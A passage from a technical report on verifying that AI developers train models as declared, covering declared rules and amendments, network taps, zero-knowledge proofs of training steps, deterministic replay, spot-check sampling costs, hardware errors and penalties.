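The trainer can declare how it will respond to events it can't predict. For example, it can declare that if the error rises above twice its recent average, training will return to the last checkpoint, skip the next 100 batches and halve the learning rate. The design already allows declared rules for some settings that change during training. If the rule leaves the trainer no choice, the auditor loses almost nothing, because the declaration still determines the whole run. The trainer only has to prove that the trigger occurred, which is possible when the trigger is based on a number the run calculates.

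This becomes harder when the trigger is a test result or someone's judgement. Meta moved to longer texts only after the model had regained its scores on short ones and could find facts hidden in long ones. A trainer could declare that rule, but unless it also proved the test results, the auditor would have to take its word for when to switch.

Rules can also leave the trainer some freedom within limits. In *Agaram 2.5B*, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, and the developers can finish from any checkpoint in that period with a short final stage. A declaration could fix the form and maximum length of that stage and leave its date open. For data, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) proposes quotas for each category in each pass through the dataset. About 8% of Llama 3's final mix was multilingual text, so a trainer might declare a maximum of 12% and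 adjust the share during the run. The published root and a content filter would still cover every document. But the trainer would choose documents after seeing the weights, which brings back some of the opportunity for forging that early commitment removes.

Any rule about restarts must also say whether discarded steps count towards the ceiling. The last 6,800 steps of the BloombergGPT run used compute but contributed nothing to the chosen model. If such steps did not count, a trainer could run the same stretch of training several times in different versions, keep the best one and report only the compute for that version.

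### Dated amendments

A rule written before training starts can't cover web pages that don't exist yet. For those pages, the trainer could publish an amendment dated before the first training step it applies to. The amendment would be a new commitment containing the hash of the old one and a fingerprint of the current weights. The original declaration would still cover everything before that step.

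An amendment gives weaker assurance than the original declaration, because the trainer can choose new data to suit the current weights and the auditor has less time to examine that data. The auditor would also need to test any new specification on the machines, as at the start of the run. Peigné and colleagues estimate that such a test costs about $1,000 with a small batch, so the expense is unlikely to prevent it.

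Secrecy is more of a problem, because if the trainer replaces one private specification with another, the auditor sees only that the hash has changed. That could mean a lower learning rate or twice as many layers. The trainer could avoid this by putting the specification's fields in a Merkle tree instead of under a single hash. It could then show that the fields for layers and operations were the same as before, and that only the learning rate had changed, without revealing any of their values.

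### Limits on amendments

A regulator could also decide in advance which parts of the declaration a trainer may amend. The entry for the initial weights should never change, because it records the weights as they were at the start of the run. Raising the compute ceiling, changing the training regime or weakening the data filter should require new permission, because the declaration wouldn't constrain a trainer who could make these changes alone.

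Changes to the learning rate or gradient clipping could be much easier to make, because they don't alter the compute per step, the documents or the regime, and so reduce assurance about the public claims very little. A rule that let the trainer cut the learning rate up to three times, by up to half each time, would cover all three cuts in the BloombergGPT run. Replacing broken chips or changing the number of chips also leaves the claims intact, although the auditor would need the new order of addition to replay later steps.

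New data should have to pass the original filter and come with their own Merkle root. A regulator might also cap the amount, but a cap of 1% on a run of 15.6 trillion tokens would still allow 156 billion, far more than a trainer would need to teach a model a dangerous skill.

### From training code to a specification

Trainers write their software in frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, and nobody has built a converter from these to the schema's format. A converter would have to record every operation in the forward and backward passes, match each one to an entry in the schema, and add the optimiser and the communication between chips. Peigné and colleagues say it should produce the same specification from equivalent code and stop with an error when it meets an operation it doesn't recognise. If it silently skipped the operation instead, the specification would not match the run.

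Existing tools can produce parts of the declaration. Akgül and colleagues describe a PyTorch tool that records the steps of light fine-tuning, in which most of the model's weights stay fixed. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that automatically produces a signed record of the data, settings and software used in training. The platform accepts only pre-approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, and users can't run their own code. Frontier developers would find this hard to accept because they constantly write new code. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar record that also covers code versions, random seeds and chip drivers. This record is attached to the finished model, so it is an ex-post attestation, but its contents are a useful guide to what a converter could miss.

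Peigné and colleagues argue that errors in the converter would not help a cheat. The auditor checks the run against the committed specification, so a faulty specification makes an honest trainer's proof fail rather than making a false proof pass. But if a scheme treats a failed proof as evidence of cheating, an honest trainer with a bug in its converter would look like a cheat. Trainers would need a chance to test their specifications on small runs before a failed proof could count against them.

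## Tying the declaration to the machines that do the training

A trainer could publish a flawless declaration and then train a different model. To prevent this, Peigné and colleagues have the trainer prove one real training step at the start and publish fingerprints of its intermediate results at every later step. A network tap, a device on the cluster's cables, separately fingerprints the traffic between machines. The auditor can pick a step and demand a proof that the declared calculation, done in the chips' own arithmetic, connects all these fingerprints.

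### The first step

The genesis proof comes after the trainer has published its commitment and before the main run starts:

1. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset.
2. The trainer takes the documents at those positions and runs one full training step on them from the declared initial weights, including the backward pass and the optimiser.
3. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that the documents sit at those positions under the published root, that the step followed the specification, and that it produced a particular set of new weights.
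4. The fingerprint of the new weights becomes the first link in a public chain, to which every later step adds a link.

The trainer can't prepare a fake step in advance because it doesn't know which documents the auditor will pick. A full step also runs the whole training program, so any difference between the program and the specification should make the proof fail. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné and colleagues estimate that the proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, or less with a very small batch.

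A trainer could still pass this test honestly and then load different software an hour later. The proof also doesn't show which machines did the work, so the design requires the proof to match the traffic the tap recorded during the step.

### A record of every step

At every training step, the chips fingerprint six intermediate results in each layer: its input, its output and four sets of numbers from attention. With 126 layers, that makes 756 fingerprints per step. The trainer adds them to the public chain, whose entries are linked by hashes, as in Liu and Sharma's record.

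Before training, the auditor picks a random number that will determine which steps it checks, and publishes only a commitment to that number. This keeps the choice secret during the run and stops the auditor from changing it after seeing the record. Once the record is complete, the auditor signs the last link and reveals the number, and a public formula turns it into a list of steps, layers and entries to check.

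To answer a challenge, the trainer needs the weights from the chosen step. At 810 gigabytes per copy of the 405-billion-parameter model, keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. The common AdamW optimiser also keeps two running averages for every weight, and storing those in 32-bit precision would bring the total to about 400 terabytes. Keeping the weights alone from all 1.2 million steps of such a run would take nearly a million terabytes. For older steps, the trainer must therefore recreate the weights from a saved checkpoint, or the auditor must finish checking each stretch of training before the trainer deletes it. If the trainer can't produce the weights from a chosen step, the auditor counts that as a failure and doesn't pick another.

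Fingerprinting also slows training, because the intermediate results come to about 35 gigabytes for every 2,048 tokens. Peigné and colleagues estimate a slowdown of 1.6–3.3% for a simple version of the software and 0.5–1.5% for an optimised one. The second estimate could be optimistic, because the trainer has to use a hash function that is efficient to verify inside a zero-knowledge proof, and such functions run slowly on ordinary hardware. They assume that an H100 can hash 80–120 gigabytes per second, but commercial network processors hash less than one gigabyte per second with this kind of function. They plan to measure the actual overhead on H100s but have not yet done so.

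### An independent witness on the cables

Every fingerprint described so far comes from the trainer, so a dishonest trainer could train one model and invent a consistent record for another. The network tap makes this much harder. The machines in a large cluster, usually with eight chips each, constantly exchange numbers over cables. The tap copies this traffic, strips out packet details that vary from run to run, and puts hashes of the rest into a Merkle tree. When the auditor checks a step, the numbers in the trainer's record must match those that crossed the cables.

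An invented run produces no traffic. A trainer could send fake messages to match its record, but it would first have to calculate the numbers the declared run would produce, which would take about as much computation as doing the run.

The auditor could install its own tap, or rely on a programmable network card with signed software that reports the traffic passing through it. The card would be easier to introduce because some clusters already have such cards, but the auditor would have to trust its manufacturer. Nvidia's BlueField-3 can hash about 10 gigabytes per second, which Peigné and colleagues consider marginal for a frontier cluster. Ordinary taps are already on sale, but the group's open problems include an open design that hashes at 400 gigabits per second and has formally verified circuits.

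It is harder to work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model, because Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, arranges data differently depending on its settings, and many messages contain partial sums. The trainer could use a modified library with a fixed format, or add a small program that gives the tap a standardised copy of each message. Nvidia could also provide a mode with a documented format. Without one of these, the auditor can't compare the tap's fingerprints with the trainer's.

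The tap also can't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine. According to Baker and colleagues, intercepting it would require changing proprietary technology that carries terabytes per second. Even traffic between machines is difficult to monitor during training. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes placing taps mainly at the outer edge of a group of machines. That works well for models answering users' questions, because the text going in and out takes little bandwidth. For training, the auditor would need a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal links.

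Peigné and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the tap is trustworthy. They don't cover cases where the trainer breaks into it or colludes with whoever built it.

### Proofs in the chips' own arithmetic

Zero-knowledge proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and constantly round the results. Earlier systems converted the model to whole numbers and proved the converted calculation. That can be enough to show that a model gave a certain answer, but it doesn't show what the chips did during training, and the results of the converted calculation would not match the fingerprints.

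Peigné and colleagues instead describe the chips' rounding inside the proof. They split each floating-point number into three whole numbers: its sign, its exponent and its digits. They then write algebraic constraints for how the chip multiplies two such numbers, adds the product to a running sum and rounds the result. Each multiply-and-add step takes about 90 constraints. Functions of a single 16-bit number are simpler because a table can list the outputs for all 65,536 possible inputs.

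The chips do the calculation. The trainer supplies their results to the proof program, which checks that they match the published fingerprints and that the arithmetic is right. Checking all the arithmetic in one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would require about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. If 1,024 chips together checked a billion constraints per second, the assumed speed, that would take more than 170 years.

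For exact arithmetic, a well-known shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm would help. To check that multiplying two grids A and B gives C, the auditor picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes far less work than repeating the full multiplication. But with floating-point numbers, the two sides round at different points, so they can differ even when C is correct.

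The proof program therefore checks a random sample of 4,605 entries in each grid. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling cuts the work for a step to about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which gives the estimate of seven hours. Checking an attention entry takes more computation because the chips never store the intermediate results, so the program samples only 500, and the chance of missing a 1% error rate rises to about 0.7%.

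The seven-hour estimate also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, while Meta's largest batches for this model had 16 million. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving a full training step at that size would take much longer. An auditor could avoid this by checking only one machine's share of the batch.

Different chips also add and round numbers in different ways, so engineers currently have to write the constraints for each type of chip by hand. If the constraints don't match the chip, an honest trainer's proof fails, and nobody has settled how many tests would show that they match.

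### One step on two machines

Peigné and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a two-layer network spread over two machines. The version below uses invented numbers and gives each layer a single weight, 3 on machine 1 and 0.5 on machine 2. A function called ReLU between the layers replaces negative numbers with zero. The input is 2 and the correct output is 1.

1. Machine 1 multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6. ReLU leaves this unchanged, and machine 1 sends 6 to machine 2.
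2. Machine 2 multiplies 6 by 0.5 and gets 3, which is 2 too high.
3. Machine 2 calculates the gradient for its own weight, 2 × 6 = 12, and sends 2 × 0.5 = 1 back to machine 1.
4. Machine 1 calculates the gradient for its weight, 1 × 2 = 2.
5. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 2.98 and 0.38.

The trainer publishes fingerprints of the inputs, outputs, gradients and new weights. The tap fingerprints the two messages, 6 and 1. Suppose the auditor then challenges the output of machine 1. The trainer must prove all of the following without revealing any of the numbers:

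- The fingerprint of the layer's input contains 2.
- The fingerprint of the weights contains 3.
- In the chip's arithmetic, 2 × 3 gives 6, and the fingerprint of the output contains 6.
- ReLU turns 6 into 6.
- The same 6 appears at the right place in the message the tap recorded.

Suppose machine 1 secretly used a weight of 5 instead of 3, and so sent 10 instead of 6. If the trainer's record shows 6, it won't match the tap's reading. If the record shows 10, the trainer can't produce a valid proof, because 2 × 3 is not 10. If the trainer also changes the recorded weight to 5, it won't match the weight fixed at the end of the previous step.

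The full protocol checks that the input came from the declared dataset, but the code in the original example does not. Without this check, a trainer could perform every multiplication correctly on forbidden documents.

### Getting the same numbers twice

The trainer answers a challenge by running the step again, and if a single bit differs, the fingerprint won't match. The design therefore depends on deterministic replay, which requires adding numbers in a fixed order. AI chips normally save time by adding partial results in whatever order they arrive, and a fixed order makes some parts of the chip wait for others.

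Peigné and colleagues measured this cost by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s:

| Tokens per text | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which on its own takes 23–82% longer in deterministic mode. The slowdown grows with the length of the text, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on texts of up to 131,072 tokens in the final stages of training. The measurements don't show how large the slowdown would be at that length or on thousands of chips.

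They also cover only one way of dividing the work, in which each chip processes different data and temporarily gathers the full weights of each layer. Frontier developers often also use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's grids across the chips in a machine, so the chips have to add up their partial results in every layer. In the paper's tests, Nvidia's fast method for adding them up stopped being deterministic once messages exceeded 128 megabytes. The two deterministic alternatives lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth.

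The paper gives conflicting estimates of the slowdown. It says in one place that the better alternative could add 6–10% to the time for a step, and in another that the effect should be small because the chips can calculate while they communicate. It proposes, but does not build, a special routine with a fixed order of addition for the eight chips in a machine.

Exact replay of a training run is possible in a system designed for it. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips. Donaghy and colleagues did something similar in the open with their 1.6-billion-parameter model. But a new driver or a replacement chip of another type can change the rounding, which may make bit-exact results impractical across a whole software stack. Exact replay is still unproven on Nvidia clusters with tensor parallelism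 and frequent software updates.

Cankaya suggests leaving the trainer's software mostly as it is and recording enough detail to reproduce its rounding elsewhere. The record would include the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size and how the chips divided the work. Cankaya has demonstrated this with an emulator for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only for answering prompts, not for training, and the emulator is slow. The trainer would still need to avoid additions whose order depends on chance.

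A deterministic program can still give a wrong result when a chip makes an undetected error. Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. Spread over 1.2 million steps, they would affect fewer than one step in a thousand, so an auditor who checked 1,000 random steps might find at most about one. A single failed check would therefore be weak evidence of cheating. But a trainer could try to pass off deliberate changes as chip errors, and nobody yet has a statistical test that reliably separates the two.

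### The cost to the trainer

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné and colleagues put the total cost to the trainer at about 2–10% of the training budget, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run:

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Fingerprinting | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
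| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

The estimate leaves out the taps and the overhead of tensor parallelism, which Meta used for this model. If tensor parallelism added 6–10%, the total would be roughly 8–20%. The auditor's challenges would add well under 1% under the suggested schedule. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

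### Re-running the work in a guarded room

With zero-knowledge proofs, the auditor never handles the trainer's data or weights. The main alternative is to re-run parts of the training on computers that have access to everything but output only a verdict. Cankaya prefers re-running, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option "if and when they mature".

In Cankaya's plan, the trainer, the auditor and a third party each provide a small cluster. All three clusters sit in the trainer's data centre, cut off from outside networks. Each receives the same sample of the trainer's records and repeats the calculation. A result is released only if all three conclusions match.

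The design uses three clusters because rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its transistors, a change that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

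Each party can still use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation. A small, trusted computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the result that the trainer claimed. Without that result, a compromised chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

The weak point is secrecy, because the auditor's computers handle unencrypted weights and training data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a different result from the others, so the parties would have to limit how many mismatches they tolerate. They would also need guards, radio shielding and power-line filters.

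Baker and colleagues describe a similar "trusted cluster", in which the auditor supplies and runs the computers while the trainer controls the room and everything that leaves it. If people rather than programs inspect the material, they too might leak it. One remedy is to keep volunteer inspectors physically isolated, an idea Baker and colleagues credit to Harack and colleagues (2025).

### Trusting chips or software

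Secure hardware could make much of this unnecessary. Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs an approved program on encrypted data and signs the result. A chip could use it to certify which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues consider this the most direct way to see what chips do, but doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

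Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal developed by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, move the checking to a separate device. It sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and inspects the data going in and out. Engineers can design such a device for security without slowing the AI chip. Baker and colleagues note that simpler versions could fit existing clusters, but the strongest ones would require redesigning the hardware around the chip. Peigné and colleagues object that only a handful of companies could make such secure hardware, which is a problem when states don't trust those companies. Open designs would avoid this problem, but Peigné and colleagues think they would take even longer because countries would have to agree on them.

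Signed software records, such as those from AIBoMGen, are much easier to introduce. But as with Liu and Sharma's recording software, a trainer that controls the program and its signing key can produce a false record. These records are therefore most useful when an independent company runs the training platform, or when the trainer is honest and the auditor mainly wants to catch mistakes.

The zero-knowledge design also depends on trusted hardware, because without a trustworthy tap the trainer could invent the whole record. Unlike re-execution, it does not require the auditor to have a computer that can read the trainer's secrets. Both approaches need commitments, accurate replay and some independent evidence of what the machines did. A regulator could start with re-execution in a guarded room and switch to zero-knowledge proofs later, keeping most of the system. Rival states have more reason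 to wait for the proofs, since each would fear that the other's computers were built to steal its weights.

### How close the design is to working

According to Peigné and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the cost of training by about 5 × 10⁵. At that rate, verifying a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The new design is far cheaper mainly because it checks small samples from selected steps, which also makes its guarantee weaker.

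The paper's 36-month forecast for a proof of concept would mean mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. The comparison somewhat favours the paper's own design, because the longer period includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, while a proof of concept would come before any large-scale installation. The taps are new hardware too, although engineers could build them from reprogrammable chips and avoid the wait for a new chip design.

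The first version would also cover only dense models. Many leading models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through a few parts of the network that the model selects as it runs. The trainer would have to commit to these selections and prove that the model made them correctly. The design also doesn't yet cover training spread across several data centres, where different organisations may control the cables.

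The greatest technical risk is the backward pass. Peigné and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradients, for a full language model in the chips' native arithmetic. Existing systems had proved light fine-tuning with simplified arithmetic, or the training of much smaller image models. As a modest first target, they propose proving the gradients of a language model with at least a million parameters, matching the chip's results bit for bit. If this proves impossible, they write, they will have to redesign the protocol. A model that small is cheap to train, so a funder could pay for this test before committing money to taps and new communication software.

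## Deciding how many spot checks to make

Even if every proof works as designed, each one covers only the part of the run that the auditor picks. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking one full training step would cost about $14,000. Checking every step of a 100,000-step run would cost about $1.4 billion, for a model that cost perhaps $100 million to train. The auditor therefore has to check a sample of steps, and the sample's size determines which violations the auditor is likely to find.

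### The chance of missing a violation

Suppose the trainer departs from its declaration in a share f of the steps, and the auditor picks steps at random. One check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss it with probability

(1 − f)^k

If 10% of the steps deviate, one check misses 90% of the time, two checks miss 81% of the time, and ten checks miss 35% of the time. To detect the violation with probability c, the auditor needs

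k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

checks, rounded up. For 99% detection when 1% of steps deviate, this gives 459. When f is small, k is roughly 4.6 / f, so a trainer that cheats a tenth as often forces the auditor to check ten times as much. Shavit found the same pattern for physical inspections of chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, he calculated that 90% detection would take about 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, but only 60 for a run 400 times larger.

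The formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss, because an auditor doesn't pick the same step twice. It also assumes that an auditor who checks a bad step always recognises it. If the auditor does so only with probability d, the chance of a miss rises to (1 − fd)^k.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared the formula with real checks on small neural networks. Their simulated cheat trained for only part of the run and invented the rest of the record, and the auditor re-ran ten random segments. When the cheat invented 10% of the run, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the false records would pass, and 31–49% passed. When it invented 30%, the formula predicted 3%, and 2–4% passed. In the worst group, 22 of 45 false records passed. In 21 of these, the auditor had picked no invented segment. In the other, it had picked a segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were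 real, and the result fell within the permitted rounding error.

### Steps, layers and entries

In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the auditor samples steps from the run, layers within a step, and entries within the grids of numbers that each operation produces. It catches a violation only if it samples a step, layer and entry that the violation affected.

At the lowest level, sampling 4,605 entries leaves only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing a deviation that affects 1% of entries. But if the trainer has tampered with a single step out of 100,000 and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the auditor has only a 1% chance of picking the tampered step. Sampling ten times as many entries would not improve that chance, and it would raise the cost of each check about eightfold, by the paper's cost breakdown.

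The auditor might do better to spend less on each check and check more steps. Checking 461 entries per grid instead of 4,605 would still catch a trainer who altered 1% of the entries 99% of the time. Each check would cost about a third as much, so the auditor could check three times as many steps on the same budget. But if a trainer altered only 0.1% of the entries, a check of the altered step would miss it 63% of the time, compared with 1% of the time with 4,605 entries.

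The same calculation applies to layers. If the trainer alters one of 126 layers in 1% of the steps, a check of one random layer in one random step has a 1 in 12,600 chance of finding the alteration.

Large batches can add a fourth level, because the $14,000 price covers only 2,048 tokens. An auditor who saves money by checking only one of 128 groups of chips that work on different data has a 1 in 12,800 chance per check of catching a trainer who cheats in one group during 1% of the steps.

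### What full-step checks would cost

At $14,000 each, and assuming that a check covers everything in its step, the number of checks and their total cost would be:

| Share of steps that deviate | 50% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 ($98,000) | 29 ($406,000) | 44 ($616,000) |
| 1% | 69 ($970,000) | 299 ($4.2 million) | 459 ($6.4 million) |
| 0.1% | 693 ($9.7 million) | 2,995 ($42 million) | 4,603 ($64 million) |

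On a $100 million run, a 99% chance of detection therefore adds 6.4% to the cost if 1% of the steps deviate, and 64% if 0.1% do. Shavit argued that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one. But 0.1% of training is not negligible. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be 15.6 billion tokens.

All of these prices are estimates. The $14,000 figure assumes that a full-step proof takes seven hours and that each chip-hour costs $2, and Peigné and colleagues say the proving speed behind the seven-hour estimate may be optimistic. Each multiply-and-add step could also need anywhere from 50 to 150 constraints, and that range alone would put the price of 459 checks between $3.7 million and $11 million.

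### A cheaper mixture of checks

Peigné and colleagues also propose a much cheaper programme for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the check covers | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

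The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. This programme would work well against a trainer that invents whole steps, because any check on an invented step should fail. If the trainer invented 0.1% of the steps, the 10,610 checks would almost certainly include at least one invented step.

The programme is much weaker against a change in one place. Each layer of this model has seven multiplications by weights, and each multiplication has one forward and two backward parts, so the 126 layers contain 2,646 parts. If the trainer alters one of these parts in 1% of the steps and the auditor spreads its checks evenly, the whole programme has roughly a 17% chance of finding the change. More than half of that chance comes from the ten full-step checks. If the trainer alters only 0.1% of the steps, the chance falls to about 2%.

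Spot checks can also miss swapped training data. A check on layer 60 would still pass, because detecting the swap requires tracing the input back to the declared dataset.

The auditor is more likely to catch cheating if it concentrates checks that need few resources where cheating would help the trainer most, such as the data input and the weight update. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for customers of AI companies, recommends adapting the sample to the threats that matter most and keeping those priorities secret. Every other part of the run still needs some chance of being checked, because otherwise a trainer who guesses the priorities can cheat there.

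Peigné and colleagues chose the mixture to cover many kinds of violation and did not derive it from a target probability of detection. For a trainer that may cheat in any way and adapts to the audit, they budget 500 to 1,000 full-step checks, at a cost of $7–14 million. This is the fairer estimate of what a general guarantee costs, and it excludes the trainer's 2–10% overhead for deterministic training and fingerprints. Verifying a compute ceiling takes far fewer checks, because hidden compute tends to leave traces in many places.

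### Keeping the sample secret

These probabilities assume that the trainer can't predict which steps the auditor will check. A random number, the audit seed, determines the sample. If the trainer learned the seed through even one leak during a months-long run, while it could still change its record, the trainer could cheat in every step outside the sample and pass every check.

A public source of randomness would remove the need to keep a secret. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use a network of independent computers that jointly publish a new random number every three seconds. The owner of a dataset first registers fingerprints of all its items. A number published a few seconds later then selects the sample. Neither the owner nor the auditor can know the number in advance, and anyone can later confirm that the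 sample matches it.

The owner could still cheat by registering several slightly different versions and showing the auditor only the one with the luckiest sample. In an example by Karamuk and colleagues, an auditor samples 100 items out of 1,000, of which ten are bad. The owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one version and 88% of the time with five. They prevent this by allowing only one registration under a name agreed in advance.

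The design also counts a missing answer as a failed check, so an owner who dislikes the sample can't get a new one just by blaming a technical fault.

### Storing the run until the audit

At 81 terabytes of weights per 100 steps, the trainer can't easily store a whole run until the audit.

Recreating steps from saved checkpoints takes a lot of computation. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it has to re-run about 500 steps on average to get from the previous checkpoint to a randomly chosen step. With 459 checks spread across the run, the trainer would have to repeat nearly 80% of its training.

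Peigné and colleagues therefore describe an audit in which the auditor divides the run into short windows and publishes a commitment to a separate seed before each one begins. When a window ends, the trainer freezes its record, the auditor reveals the seed, and the trainer proves the selected steps, then deletes the data needed for those proofs. With windows of 100 steps, the trainer stores about 81 terabytes of weights at a time, plus whatever it needs for unfinished proofs.

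Those proofs take longer than the windows. If the run lasts 100 days, 100 steps take 2.4 hours, while a full-step proof takes seven hours on 1,024 chips. The trainer can handle this by keeping only the selected steps. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a similar method reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their small experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out a problem with fixing the number of checks in advance. If the auditor plans exactly ten and reveals them window by window, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest of the run, which on average is the last 9% of training. They suggest giving each segment its own independent chance of selection. For 459 expected checks in 100,000 steps, each step would have a 0.459% chance, whatever the auditor had already picked. The total would vary somewhat from run to run, so the auditor would need to budget for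 more than 459 checks.

Windows also weaken the formal case for the design, because Peigné and colleagues proved their bound on missed violations for a single audit at the end of the run. They say the bound doesn't automatically carry over to windows.

### Failed checks in honest runs

An honest trainer can also fail a check because of undetected chip errors, known as silent data corruption. Repeating the check on other chips can rule out an error during the check, but not one during the original training.

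In a run of 100,000 steps, the 100 to 1,000 errors that Peigné and colleagues expect would affect 0.1–1% of steps, the same range as the violations in the lower rows of the first table. An auditor who makes 459 full-step checks would find at least one failure in 37% of honest runs at the lower rate and 99% at the higher rate.

Records from real training runs suggest that silent corruption is rarer than Peigné and colleagues assume, at least counting only errors that somebody noticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's run used about 16,000 chips, so six events come to about one per 3.5 million chip-hours. Peigné and colleagues assume one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Unnoticed errors could explain the difference, or the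 assumed rate could be too high.

Some errors are easy to overlook. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations in two small language models. Errors in the part of attention that decides which earlier tokens matter barely changed the models' performance at first, but left the largest differences at the end of training. Most other errors in the forward pass caused a larger initial change, which later training largely repaired.

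The errors also cluster in a few machines. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 37 interruptions from numerical faults and silent corruption in Meta's training on about 32,000 chips. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took several days. To find such machines, Meta runs the same deterministic training repeatedly and looks for results that differ. An auditor could require this test after a failed check. Finding a machine that keeps making errors would support the trainer's claim that faulty hardware caused the failure, but wouldn't prove it, since a trainer could keep a faulty machine as an excuse.

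The auditor can also tolerate a few failures. Suppose hardware errors affect 0.1% of steps and a cheating trainer alters another 1%. If the auditor makes 459 checks and acts only when three or more fail, it wrongly accuses about 1% of honest trainers. But it catches the cheat 88% of the time instead of 99%, and would need roughly twice as many checks to get back to about 99%. If hardware errors affected 1% of steps, honest and cheating trainers would be much harder to tell apart.

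It is better for the trainer to find and report its own errors before the auditor reveals the seed, because the trainer doesn't yet know which steps it will have to explain. Xia and colleagues' protection method, which repeats the most sensitive calculations and monitors others, added 1.65–6.76% to the running time of models with about a billion parameters. If those figures held at larger scale, the method would add a similar overhead to verification.

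### How penalties change the number of checks

An auditor doesn't need 99% detection if a smaller chance of getting caught is enough to discourage cheating. Suppose a trainer gains G if it escapes and loses R if the auditor catches it. If the trainer cares only about the average outcome, cheating doesn't pay when the probability of detection, p, satisfies

p ≥ G / (G + R)

Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% chance of detection is enough if the loss is at least nine times the gain. At 5%, the loss must be at least 19 times the gain.

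The required chance of detection makes a large difference to the budget. If 1% of the steps deviate, 11 full-step checks give a 10% chance of detection and cost $154,000, while a 99% chance costs $6.4 million. If the developer's loss when caught only equals its gain when not caught, the auditor needs a 50% chance, which takes 69 checks and costs nearly $1 million. For a single bad step among 100,000, even 1,000 checks would deter the developer only if the loss were at least 99 times the gain.

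Penalties have limits, however. If cheating is worth $1 billion and the trainer can lose at most $500 million, the auditor needs a two-thirds chance of detection, which takes 110 checks if 1% of the steps deviate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that trainers also respond to the risk they believe they face. An auditor therefore has reason to announce how many checks it will make but hide which steps it will check.

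Repeated audits help against a trainer that keeps cheating. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a 32% chance of detection in one yearly audit becomes 69% over three years. Repeated audits help less against a trainer that needs to break the rule only once to get the model it wants.

Relying on a few checks and a very large penalty is also risky for honest trainers. If hardware errors affect 1% of steps, an honest trainer has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of 11 checks, the same chance that a cheat who alters 1% of steps on chips that make no errors has of being caught. Imposing the full penalty after a single failure would frighten honest developers almost as much as dishonest ones. The regulator would have to respond to a failure with more checks and an inspection of the machines, and reserve the penalty for a trainer that could not explain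 the results.

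## Checking a ceiling on compute

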